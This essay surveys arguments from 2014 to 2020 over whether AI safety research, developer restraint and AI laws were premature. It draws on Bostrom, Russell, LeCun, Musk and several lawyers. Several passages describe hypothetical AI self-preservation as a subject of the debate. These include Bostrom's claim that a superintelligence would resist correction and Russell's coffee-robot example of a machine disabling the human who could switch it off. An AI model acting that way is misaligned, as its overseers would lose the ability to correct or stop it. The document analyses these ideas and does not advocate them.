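# The track record of claims that AI safety measures were premature, 2014–2020

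## What was proposed, and what it means to call a measure premature

Between 2014 and 2020, some philosophers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and technology executives proposed measures to guard against harm from AI. These safety measures were research on keeping AI systems under control, limits that developers set on their own work, and laws. Lawyers, other executives, other researchers and several public bodies replied that some or all of these measures came too early. Such a reply is a prematurity claim, and someone who makes one may still accept that the measure will make sense later.

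The AI of 2014 was narrow AI, meaning each system did one kind of task. Recent successes included speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and experimental self-driving cars. Most of them came from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the state of the art in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed by Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said the same system could learn to translate between any two languages, or to play any game on the Atari console, but AI was still "nowhere near" a person's ability to learn and plan across different fields.

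A system with that ability, about as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, would be general AI, or AGI. A superintelligence would far outdo the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom and colleagues had asked leading AI experts by what year they saw a 50% chance of a machine that could do almost any job at least as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. So a person could take the danger seriously and still think general AI was decades away, and much of the dispute was about what that timescale implied.

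### Four proposals, 2014–2017

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set off much of the argument. Its case rests on two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have a goal that people would recognise as good. The second is that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Together they imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would have reasons to resist correction and the means to succeed. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem and wanted a solution before anyone needed it. In his TED talk, he conceded that some parts of the solution may have to wait until engineers know the design of the system they are trying to control.

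In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly admiring review, Brundage (2015) found little in Bostrom's book that a government could act on beyond the broad principles of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all. Brundage also complained that many of the newspaper rebuttals missed the point by listing the failings of current AI, since Bostrom's case for starting research held even if highly intelligent systems were decades off.

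On 24 October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an audience member asked Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, about AI. According to Silicon Republic, Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by both national governments and international bodies. He did not name an agency or a rule, or say which systems the oversight should cover.

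The next proposal was milder and had far more support. After a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". It did not ask for a law or a slowdown. More than 8,000 people signed, among them Musk, Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for grants to fund the kind of research the letter described, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

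*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer document, accompanied the letter. It listed problems to work on, from proving mathematically that software meets its specification to deciding who pays when a driverless car crashes. It treated law as a subject for study, asking whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them and whether a federal robotics commission would help. More detailed research agendas followed in 2016.

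In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 short statements. One is that safety research should accompany investment in AI. Another is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A third is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures", but it doesn't specify whether a company or a state would impose them. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of participants supported each principle.

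That agreement came with some unease. One principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed it but, in the same comment, objected that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might come very soon. He thought this "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

### Research, restraint and law

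These proposals differ in who must act and what they must do. Research requires scientists to study a problem and funders to pay for the work. Restraint requires a developer to hold something back, for instance through staged release, which means publishing a model in steps and keeping the more capable versions private for a time. A legal rule binds everyone, including those who disagree with it.

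Many people called one of these measures premature and backed another. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the early literature, give two examples. In 2008–09, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers was sceptical about the risk from general AI but still thought more research on it worthwhile. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, wrote that dedicated efforts could wait while people gathered information. LeCun and Etzioni signed the 2015 letter and later argued in public against alarm about superintelligence. These positions are consistent, since the letter called only for research.

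Two analogies from the period show why it matters which measure is being called premature. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in a 2015 interview that designing specific safeguards for general AI was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He was objecting to a kind of research, and he exempted raising awareness and scoping out the possibilities. Another objector, arguing against early laws, pointed out that nobody had hurried to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to make them fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote both remarks within a paragraph and answer them together, partly by pointing to the many papers that safety researchers had published. Those papers go some way towards answering Littman, though their number does not show that the work was useful. They do not address the objection to early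 laws.

### The four parts of a prematurity claim

"It is too early" packs several assertions into one phrase. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections, lists separately the views that advanced AI is too far off, that there will be time to prepare, and that safety work is impossible today. A fuller division has four parts, and each can be true while the others are false:

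- **Distance.** The dangerous capability is far off.
- **Warning.** A warning sign, meaning an observable event that people can recognise as the signal to act, will come before the danger does.
- **Lead time.** The measure takes so little time, from first work to being ready for use, that people can safely wait for the sign before starting.
- **Cost.** Acting now costs more than it gains.

Public argument focused mostly on how far off the risk was, which by itself settles little. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who helped draft the 2015 research priorities, explained why in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. When to start worrying about a problem, he argued, depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution takes. In his example, if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would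 wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

The relation is simple enough to write down. Let *W* be the year of the warning sign, *L* the lead time in years and *T* the year the danger arrives. Waiting for the sign is safe if

*W* + *L* ≤ *T*.

A measure can wait for a warning sign only if the time between the sign and the danger, *T* − *W*, is at least as long as the measure's lead time, *L*. If a danger is forty years away but gives two years' notice, a measure that takes five years to build will come too late if work starts only when the sign appears. If a danger is six years away but gives four years' notice, there is ample time after the sign to build a measure that takes one year. If no sign is coming, work has to start by *T* − *L*, and since nobody knows *T*, the start date has to be a guess.

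Unlike the other three parts, the drawbacks of acting early can justify waiting on their own. If early work would be useless, postponing it does no harm, however close the danger is. Littman made this point, and Bostrom partly granted it in his concession about unknown designs. Early work also takes up attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who considers ethical concern a scarce resource that unlikely futures should not use up. A badly aimed rule can also do harm. Acting early means relying on poor knowledge, but waiting means acting on something already entrenched, a bind known as the Collingridge dilemma.

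Advocates of early work argued that even a small chance of disaster can justify preparation. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying although the house will probably not burn down. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared it to research on asteroid impacts. Even on a high estimate, the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century is below 0.1%, yet most people think the subject worth studying, and general AI within a century looked far likelier. Both arguments work well for modest research budgets, but they do not carry over to a law or a halt in development, which would impose much larger burdens on people, some of whom did not agree to them.

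Parts of a claim that a measure is premature can be right while others are wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in March 2016 an executive says, "We don't need a law on cloned voices yet. No computer will pass for a particular person on the telephone before 2026, and if that changes we'll see it coming and can legislate then." The events in the table are also invented.

| Part | What the executive is committed to | What then happens | Result |
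|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No convincing clone before 2026 | A laboratory system fools listeners in 2021 | False |
| Warning | A visible sign comes first | A 2019 demonstration fools listeners for a few seconds | True |
| Lead time | A law begun at the sign is ready in time | The law takes four years and comes into force in 2023 | False if the danger begins in 2021; true if it begins when fraudsters take up the method, in 2024 |
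| Cost | A law in 2016 would have done more harm than good | Nobody passes one, so this rests on a judgement about the bill then on offer | Open |

Whether the advice was good depends on the last row. If the 2016 bill would have made telephone companies install detectors tuned to the robotic speech of the time, they would have spent money on equipment that was useless by 2021, and the executive was right to oppose it despite getting the date wrong by five years. If the bill only banned using a machine to impersonate someone without consent, the advice was bad, because the ban would have worked against any technique without burdening honest callers.

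### Scoring an old claim

To judge whether a claim was true, we need its exact words and its date. The standard cautionary example is a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, which people began citing early in the AI debate. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite Rutherford as having said in 1933 that nuclear energy was "moonshine", to show how badly experts can misjudge what is possible. Russell, in *Scientific American*, quotes a full sentence from Rutherford and adds that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

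The longer report in *The Times*, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, is more careful. Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with the accelerators of the time, and said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He was right about that method. The blog also reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford privately saw that neutrons might release the energy and talked the idea down for fear of a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public remark did not reflect his private belief, but a scorer can mark only the public remark.

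Dates need the same care. The Future of Life Institute's web page for its open letter is now dated 28 October 2015, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) shows that the institute announced the letter on 11 January. A nine-month error matters in this field because what machines can do may change within a year.

It also matters which event the claim was about. The capability date, when a system could first do a task under test, can be years before the deployment date, when systems did it routinely in the world. The 2015 letter already listed autonomous vehicles among AI's successes, though no city yet had a driverless taxi service open to the public. Someone who said that year that driverless taxis were years away was talking about deployment, and a successful test drive does not refute them.

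Some claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison specifies no date or capability, so it can't be scored as a forecast, although one can still ask whether it was a good reason to wait. Musk's guess about the biggest existential threat can't be scored either, for the same reason.

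Hindsight can make even a firmly worded claim hard to judge fairly. Once something has happened, the signs of it look obvious and the people who missed them look foolish. Someone who said in 2015 that general AI was decades away was repeating the median view of the experts Bostrom had surveyed. If that view turns out wrong, the speaker was wrong too, but whether they were careless depends on what they could have known at the time. And if a forecaster gave an event a one-in-ten chance, its happening once doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

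The other hazard is that the most quotable remarks survive, which distorts the record on both sides. Musk's answer at MIT also compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Kedmey (2014) used that comparison in its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Sceptics' jokes about Mars and airbags have outlasted their duller, more qualified statements. The collections that preserve these remarks are also slanted. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes the arguments are wrong before the reader has seen the evidence. Official reports and dated surveys are better material because they weren't preserved for being quotable.

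## What lawyers and company executives said

In the 2016 journal article *Stifling artificial intelligence*, Gonenc Gurkaynak and Ilay Yilmaz of the law firm ELIG and Gunes Haksever of IBM Turkey, all based in Istanbul, held that it was "very early to begin thinking about regulating AIs or AI studies". The article gives their argument in enough detail for readers to check it, while most of the period's claims that a safety measure was premature survive as a sentence or two from a talk or an interview.

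### A lawyers' case for waiting

The paper argues that lawmakers cannot regulate AI without a robust definition of it, and that none exists because nobody has settled what intelligence is. It describes the AI of the day as mostly "our own intelligence re-formatted and re-cycled", running on computers that cannot learn. It calls AI "still in its infancy" and says that regulating it at this stage "would be perverse". It also argues that rules to stop a superintelligence from wiping people out are hopeless, because we can no more guess its motives than a chimpanzee can guess why a person crushes an onion.

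The paper then argues that regulating too soon would do irreparable harm to human welfare, because it would hold back a technology that has large economic benefits and might one day save the species from a natural catastrophe. It therefore proposes a "threshold ability test". Researchers would look for the point at which AI could cause concrete disadvantages large enough to offset its benefits, and lawmakers would leave the technology unregulated until then.

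They object only to restrictive laws. They would keep essential technical, health and safety standards, like those for cars, and want rules that support research into general AI and into setting safe goals for it. Their position on research is close to that of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, although they attack the letter as a presumptuous attempt to decide what benefits humanity.

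The paper never defines the threshold its test depends on. It specifies no capability or amount of harm, and it doesn't say who would measure them. One sentence describes the threshold as the point where harms offset benefits, and the next as the point where AI "becomes a competitor with the human mind". Those points could be decades apart, since a share-trading program can lose people a fortune without rivalling a human mind at anything else. Until someone defines the threshold, nobody can show that AI has crossed it, so the advice to wait applies indefinitely.

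A test that waits for concrete disadvantages depends on people noticing them in time, and an example in the same article suggests they may not. The example comes from the physicist Albert Bartlett and illustrates exponential growth. A bottle contains one bacterium at 11:00, the number of bacteria doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 but only 3% full at 11:55, when hardly any of the bacteria would see a problem, if bacteria could think. Gurkaynak and colleagues conclude that people will probably fail to notice superintelligence until it is suddenly part of their lives.

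A little arithmetic shows how early the threshold would have to be. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* years and a law takes *L* years to prepare. For the law to be ready when the capability becomes dangerous, work must start when the capability is at a fraction *f* of the dangerous level, where

*f* ≤ 2^(−*L*/*d*).

The paper quotes a doubling time of two years for computing power. If capability grew at that rate and a law took four years, work on the law would have to start when capability was a quarter of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of one year, it would have to start at a sixteenth, when there might be little harm to see. Progress in AI may not be this regular, but the paper says it is, and on that assumption the threshold belongs well before the disadvantages are plain.

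Their comparison with the internet has a similar problem. They write that governments had failed to agree on universal rules for the internet in almost 60 years, so it would be naive to think anyone could regulate AI in its infancy. This is not a reason to wait, because if universal rules are impossible they will be impossible later too, and if they are only slow to agree on, people should start early. They also report that most leading AI scientists thought human-level AI might come as soon as 2030, only 14 years after the article and well before the median dates in Bostrom's survey.

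Their account of existing AI is unreliable too. They open with AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, and say it developed strategies on its own by playing millions of games against itself. But a page later they describe computers as "lacking any skill of learning".

### Lawyers who wanted early rules

Gurkaynak and colleagues criticise one supporter of early law by name, the American lawyer John Frank Weaver. In September 2014, a month before Musk spoke at MIT, Weaver argued in Slate's *We Need to Pass Legislation on Artificial Intelligence Early and Often* that lawmakers should start at once because AI would develop "almost certainly faster than we can legislate it". Laws on minimum wages, child labour and workplace safety let ordinary Americans share in the gains of the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, but they took 100 years. By his count, about 30 years separated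 factory robots from internet shopping, and only about 20 separated the internet from AI. He thought lawmakers had never properly dealt with factory robots or internet shopping. He praised the states that already had laws on driverless cars, and California's rule that a test driver must be able to take control.

BC Law Magazine's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be a Legal Person?* (2018) covers a lecture in which Weaver called for early rules on AI because catching up later is hard. His argument did not involve superintelligence. He told his audience that "Everything is not Terminator" and that his subject was AI that duplicates only part of human intelligence. Tobacco was one of his examples of an established industry fighting regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco products in the 1990s, lost in the Supreme Court in 2000, and got the power only when Congress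 passed a law in 2009.

Legislation can move slowly even when it has sponsors from both parties. In December 2017, Democrats and Republicans introduced a bill that Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, called America's first AI legislation. Five months later he judged it "a long way from becoming law".

The dispute over driverless cars also shows that an early law can permit an activity rather than restrict it. Gurkaynak and colleagues fault Weaver for supporting "restrictive regulation" in four states, including Nevada, on cars that were not yet on sale. In the next paragraph, they list Nevada's 2011 statute as the first in the country to authorise such cars, and they later welcome similar laws abroad. A company may need such a law before it can test a car on public roads, so a legislature that thought it too early to act could have delayed those tests.

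Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, answered Weaver within two weeks. Thierer (2014), in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, proposed treating innovators as "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough analysis of benefits and costs showed a clear need for immediate limits. Until then, society could rely on education, public pressure and existing law, such as liability for defective products. This position assumes that harms will be small enough for courts to remedy afterwards. It would apply equally to a technology already in every home, so it does not depend on general AI being far off. Unlike the threshold test, Thierer's proposal includes a condition for exceptions, but it is hard to analyse thoroughly a system that nobody has built.

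Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, began studying AI law because of public warnings from Musk, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016). His resulting paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), concedes that AI has no accepted definition and that outsiders may be unable to see how a finished system works. It also concedes that developers can work without visible facilities, in scattered groups, using components that strangers wrote for other purposes.

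Scherer did not think these difficulties ruled out regulation. Lawmakers define imprecise terms all the time and accept definitions that cover slightly too much or too little. He proposed that an agency define AI and revise the definition periodically, with the legislature's approval. In response to the concern that developers would be scattered, he pointed out that Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. He expected the main advances to come from large companies that regulators could easily find, and that forecast has held up well.

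Scherer favored acting beforehand because AI systems could be difficult to control. Trading programs already acted too fast for anyone to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, they helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, before the market recovered. People can, at least in theory, reverse a share trade, but Scherer expected AI to spread to industries where they could not reverse the damage. He argued that losing control of a finished system makes its harm harder to limit but does not make its development harder to regulate.

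The law he sketched would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe but would not ban anything. A developer could submit a system's source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. If a developer sold a system without a certificate, everyone in the chain from designer to operator would be liable without proof of fault (strict liability), and a victim could recover the full sum from any one of them. Research in closed test environments would be exempt from strict liability.

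A rule like this needs no threshold or forecast, because developers owe damages only if their systems harm someone. This greatly weakens the complaint that early law must rest on guesses about the future. The rule still imposes burdens, such as insurance, paperwork and the risk that a small seller has to pay for a large company's mistake. And damages are little use after a catastrophe. Scherer accepted that if AI posed such a danger, something as strict as the approval of new medicines might be necessary. His conclusion is more modest than Weaver's, since he asks only that people examine the benefits and drawbacks of regulation "sooner rather than later".

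Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in a 2015 interview for National Magazine's *Artificial intelligence* that governments should concentrate on technologies already in use, but "with a view to rapid expansion in the future".

### The executives

On 15 July 2017 Musk made a firmer version of his MIT remark at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reports that he found regulation "irksome" but thought that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes him as saying that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He wanted government first to gain "insight" into current research. Then, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'*,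 he wanted regulators to make competing companies "pause and make sure this is safe".

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that he had spent much of his time in office trying to cut regulations. Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes him as surprised by the proposal "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* reports that he was also unsure what policymakers could do except slow development down. That was a fair complaint, because Musk had not said what the rules should contain, but it is less convincing against Musk's proposed first step, which was to find out what the laboratories were doing and so supply the knowledge Ducey wanted.

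John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was more sympathetic. He told the radio interviewer that governments usually regulate after something has got out of hand, and that by then a rule means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". Weaver made much the same argument about established industries.

When asked about AI during a live broadcast on 23 July, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017). He argued that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis, in remarks The Ladders quotes at greater length. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg gave no date and opposed no particular law. His point about the harm done by delay is a strong argument against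 halting all AI development, but a weak one against an agency that gathers information or a rule for systems that improve themselves, since neither would have to delay a tool for reading X-rays.

The executives' fullest statement had come a year earlier from Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they wrote that AI "only thrives in narrow, repetitive tasks where it is trained on many examples". They added that people had once feared that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous, and that those fears faded once millions of people used the inventions. But electricity really was dangerous, and the fear faded partly because of fuses, insulation and wiring codes. The first national wiring code in the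 United States dates from 1897.

Schmidt and Thrun thought the doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" and said that Google was already researching how to make sure people could interrupt AI systems and how to protect those systems from cyberattack. They objected to alarm and to calls for "urgent measures", but did not specify which measures they meant.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, similarly called existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity, "a real distraction" in a 2015 talk covered in Business Insider's *Google*. The same year, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. DeepMind had also reportedly asked Google to set up an ethics board. So Suleyman was objecting to one topic taking up attention, much as Nordmann had, and not to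 precautions in general.

In a policy paper, the chipmaker Intel (2017) agreed that there was "still a long way to go" before general AI, but reached the opposite conclusion to Gurkaynak and colleagues, the lawyers in Istanbul. Intel argued that because innovation in AI was "just beginning", it was "crucial now to shape the public policy environment", and that oversight by regulators would be essential for public trust. The company recommended privacy laws and wanted governments to decide which uses of AI must come with an explanation of their results.

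### Who changed position

In February 2017, eight months after his article with Thrun, Schmidt told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. Mike Norman Economics' *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (2017), a blog's repost of a Fortune story, reports that he had doubted the technology would amount to much while running Google in the 2000s, and now recognised how much the company and the world economy depended on it. He admitted misjudging what AI could do, but did not take back his view of the alarm about it. Still, his mistake is a reason to distrust an executive's sense of how far the technology will go.

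In October 2016, Mustafa Suleyman thought AI was decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale, according to Fortune (2016). By January 2024 he was calling AI "fundamentally labor replacing" over the long term, as quoted by Daniel (2024) in *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a 'fundamentally labor replacing' tool*. Those two statements are compatible. Later, when he was head of Microsoft's AI business, a Fortune headline said he expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. That forecast may also prove wrong, but it is incompatible with his 2016 view.

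Suleyman changed his position less on existential risk. In September 2023 he called it a "completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues, according to Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. Yet he had signed that year's statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A forum reply to Leong (2023), *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, mentions the signature and adds that Suleyman's new company, Inflection AI, had joined a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He gave a tactical reason for disliking the subject, saying that officials who heard talk of superintelligence decided that AI policy was too speculative for them. He did want some measures immediately, and in a Fortune article that September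 he called for a ban on the use of AI in elections "right now".

In July 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, publicly asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, which Microsoft sold, and in December he urged governments to start passing laws in 2019. His reason was that without a legal minimum, a company that turned down harmful uses would lose business to one that accepted them. His request shows that he thought voluntary restraint would not last, but it isn't evidence about when to regulate general AI, because he was writing about a technology already on the market.

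### Commercial interest

Nearly everyone who called early rules premature worked for a company that might have lost money because of them. Haksever's employer sold Watson, one of the AI systems that the Istanbul article praises. Facebook and Google were among the largest investors in AI. Trade bodies also urged caution about new rules when the White House asked for comments in 2016. Even Intel, which wanted oversight, asked governments to fund AI research and open up their data, both of which would help it sell chips.

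People who called for regulation had interests too. New AI laws create work for AI lawyers, and Weaver later chaired his firm's AI practice. Before Musk asked the governors to regulate AI, he asked some of them to lift the dealership laws that stopped Tesla selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). He predicted that companies working on AI would object to new rules, "most of them, not mine". KQED mentions critics who thought he was mainly trying to improve his brand. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and a rule that made competitors pause could have benefited him.

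Intel and Microsoft sold AI but did not oppose regulation, so self-interest alone does not explain who objected. Asking for rules does not prove good faith, however, because a large company can often afford requirements that would put a smaller rival out of business. Self-interest seems to better explain which rules people wanted than whether they wanted any. Ducey had no AI product to sell, but he raised the same objection as the executives. He also had a political reason to object, because he had made his name as a governor who cut regulations.

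## What AI researchers said

AI researchers had an advantage over the lawyers, executives and governors because they knew from daily work what the machines of the time could not do. Several used this knowledge to predict what machines would not do for decades or centuries, and others denied that a capable machine would be dangerous at all.

### A missing ingredient

On 11 November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk spoke at MIT, Robohub published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

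Brooks's argument concerned deep learning, which uses many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain and was behind most of the recent successes in machine learning. He wrote that such a program could pick out videos with cats in them without knowing what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He also argued that deep learning did not give a machine "intent" or goals, and that a malevolent machine would need intent, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than ours. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, and it could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

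Brooks did not expect faster computers to supply what was missing. He pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do, and that the researchers succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

Brooks's remark was largely right about AI in 2014, but it didn't answer Bostrom, whose argument requires only a capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal, not a malevolent one. Russell made a similar point in 2019 about another of Brooks's remarks. Brooks had said that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it would also understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that the program might understand the trouble and cause it anyway, because if people left something they value out of the goal, damage to it would not count against the program's plan.

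The essay also contradicts itself about dates. Brooks cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions, and a strong tendency to predict that it was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Yet he also wrote that AI capable of malevolence would most likely take centuries, and that we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

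If experts cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive, that is as much a reason to doubt an expert who says 300 years as one who says 20. Brooks's forecast about AI with the intentionality of a lizard runs until 2044, but he gave no test for that intentionality, so it may never be possible to score the forecast.

### Mars and aeroplanes

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which circulated as a one-line joke, came from a February 2015 interview in which he also gave an argument. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, the interviewer asked Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, whether AI might be sentient in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". As evidence, he said that programs translating between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime,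 but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

Ng said AI might turn evil hundreds or thousands of years from now, but added "I don't know". His main point was that he could not see how to work productively on something so distant. This is close to Littman's remark about airbags, and is as much a claim about the usefulness of early work as about dates. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference in March 2016 that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

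Russell's asteroid example was partly a reply to Ng. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was false, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell was right that people were working to bring the event about, so how soon it came depended partly on how hard they worked. But engineers can design an air supply before anyone lands on Mars because they know what lungs need, and it was less clear what safety measures would need to provide for a machine nobody had designed. The economist Robin Hanson pressed this objection in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a review of the book in which Russell gave the asteroid example. He thought too little was known about such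 distant systems to justify so large a demand on the field.

LeCun preferred to compare AI with aircraft. In 2019 he remarked in passing that early jetliners had lost wings and early cars had lacked seat belts. The better-known versions date from 2023 or later. TechSpot quotes him as saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930, before anyone had invented a turbojet, how to make one safe. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version set in 1920, in which he adds that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "iterative refinement". In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners took decades of careful engineering to become very safe, and that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet.

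The year 1930 is an awkward choice because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, and a turbojet aircraft first flew in 1939. Someone who raised the question in 1930 would have been nine years early, which is not long for research on a new kind of engine.

Engineers could learn from aviation accidents because each one killed a limited number of people and left evidence. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage, tested a fuselage in a water tank and traced the cause to metal fatigue. LeCun's comparison therefore holds only if AI fails visibly, on a survivable scale, and early enough for engineers to fix the fault before something worse happens. That is a sensible assumption for most faults in most products, but whether it holds for a system able to resist correction is the point in dispute. Aircraft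 are also a favourable example. Someone who compared AI with asbestos or leaded petrol would expect restrictions to arrive decades after the first evidence of harm.

### No drive to dominate

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. In their view, intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do. They deny the danger itself, so if they are right, nobody will ever need a measure against an AI takeover, no matter how capable machines become or how soon.

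When LeCun posted the article online, Russell replied in the comments, and Yoshua Bengio tried to work out where the two disagreed. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning.

Russell offered a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The reward is 1, and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is the better plan whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct to survive.

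Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate and could build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Both were adding a cost to pressing the button. Let *q* be the chance that people retaliate and stop the robot, and *d* a penalty that the designer attaches to harming anyone. Pressing is then the best plan only if

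*q* + *d* < *p*.

Zador in effect expected *q* to be large, and LeCun expected *d* to be large. Russell set both to zero to show that dangerous behaviour does not require emotions. The arithmetic supports him on that point, but it does not show how a real machine would behave. However, *q* should fall as machines become more capable than the people trying to stop them, and *d* protects only what the designer thought to include.

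The argument then turned to objectives used in practice. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company with billions of users had given its system the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable that side effects had appeared and people had corrected them. He expected machines to be easier to correct than children or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

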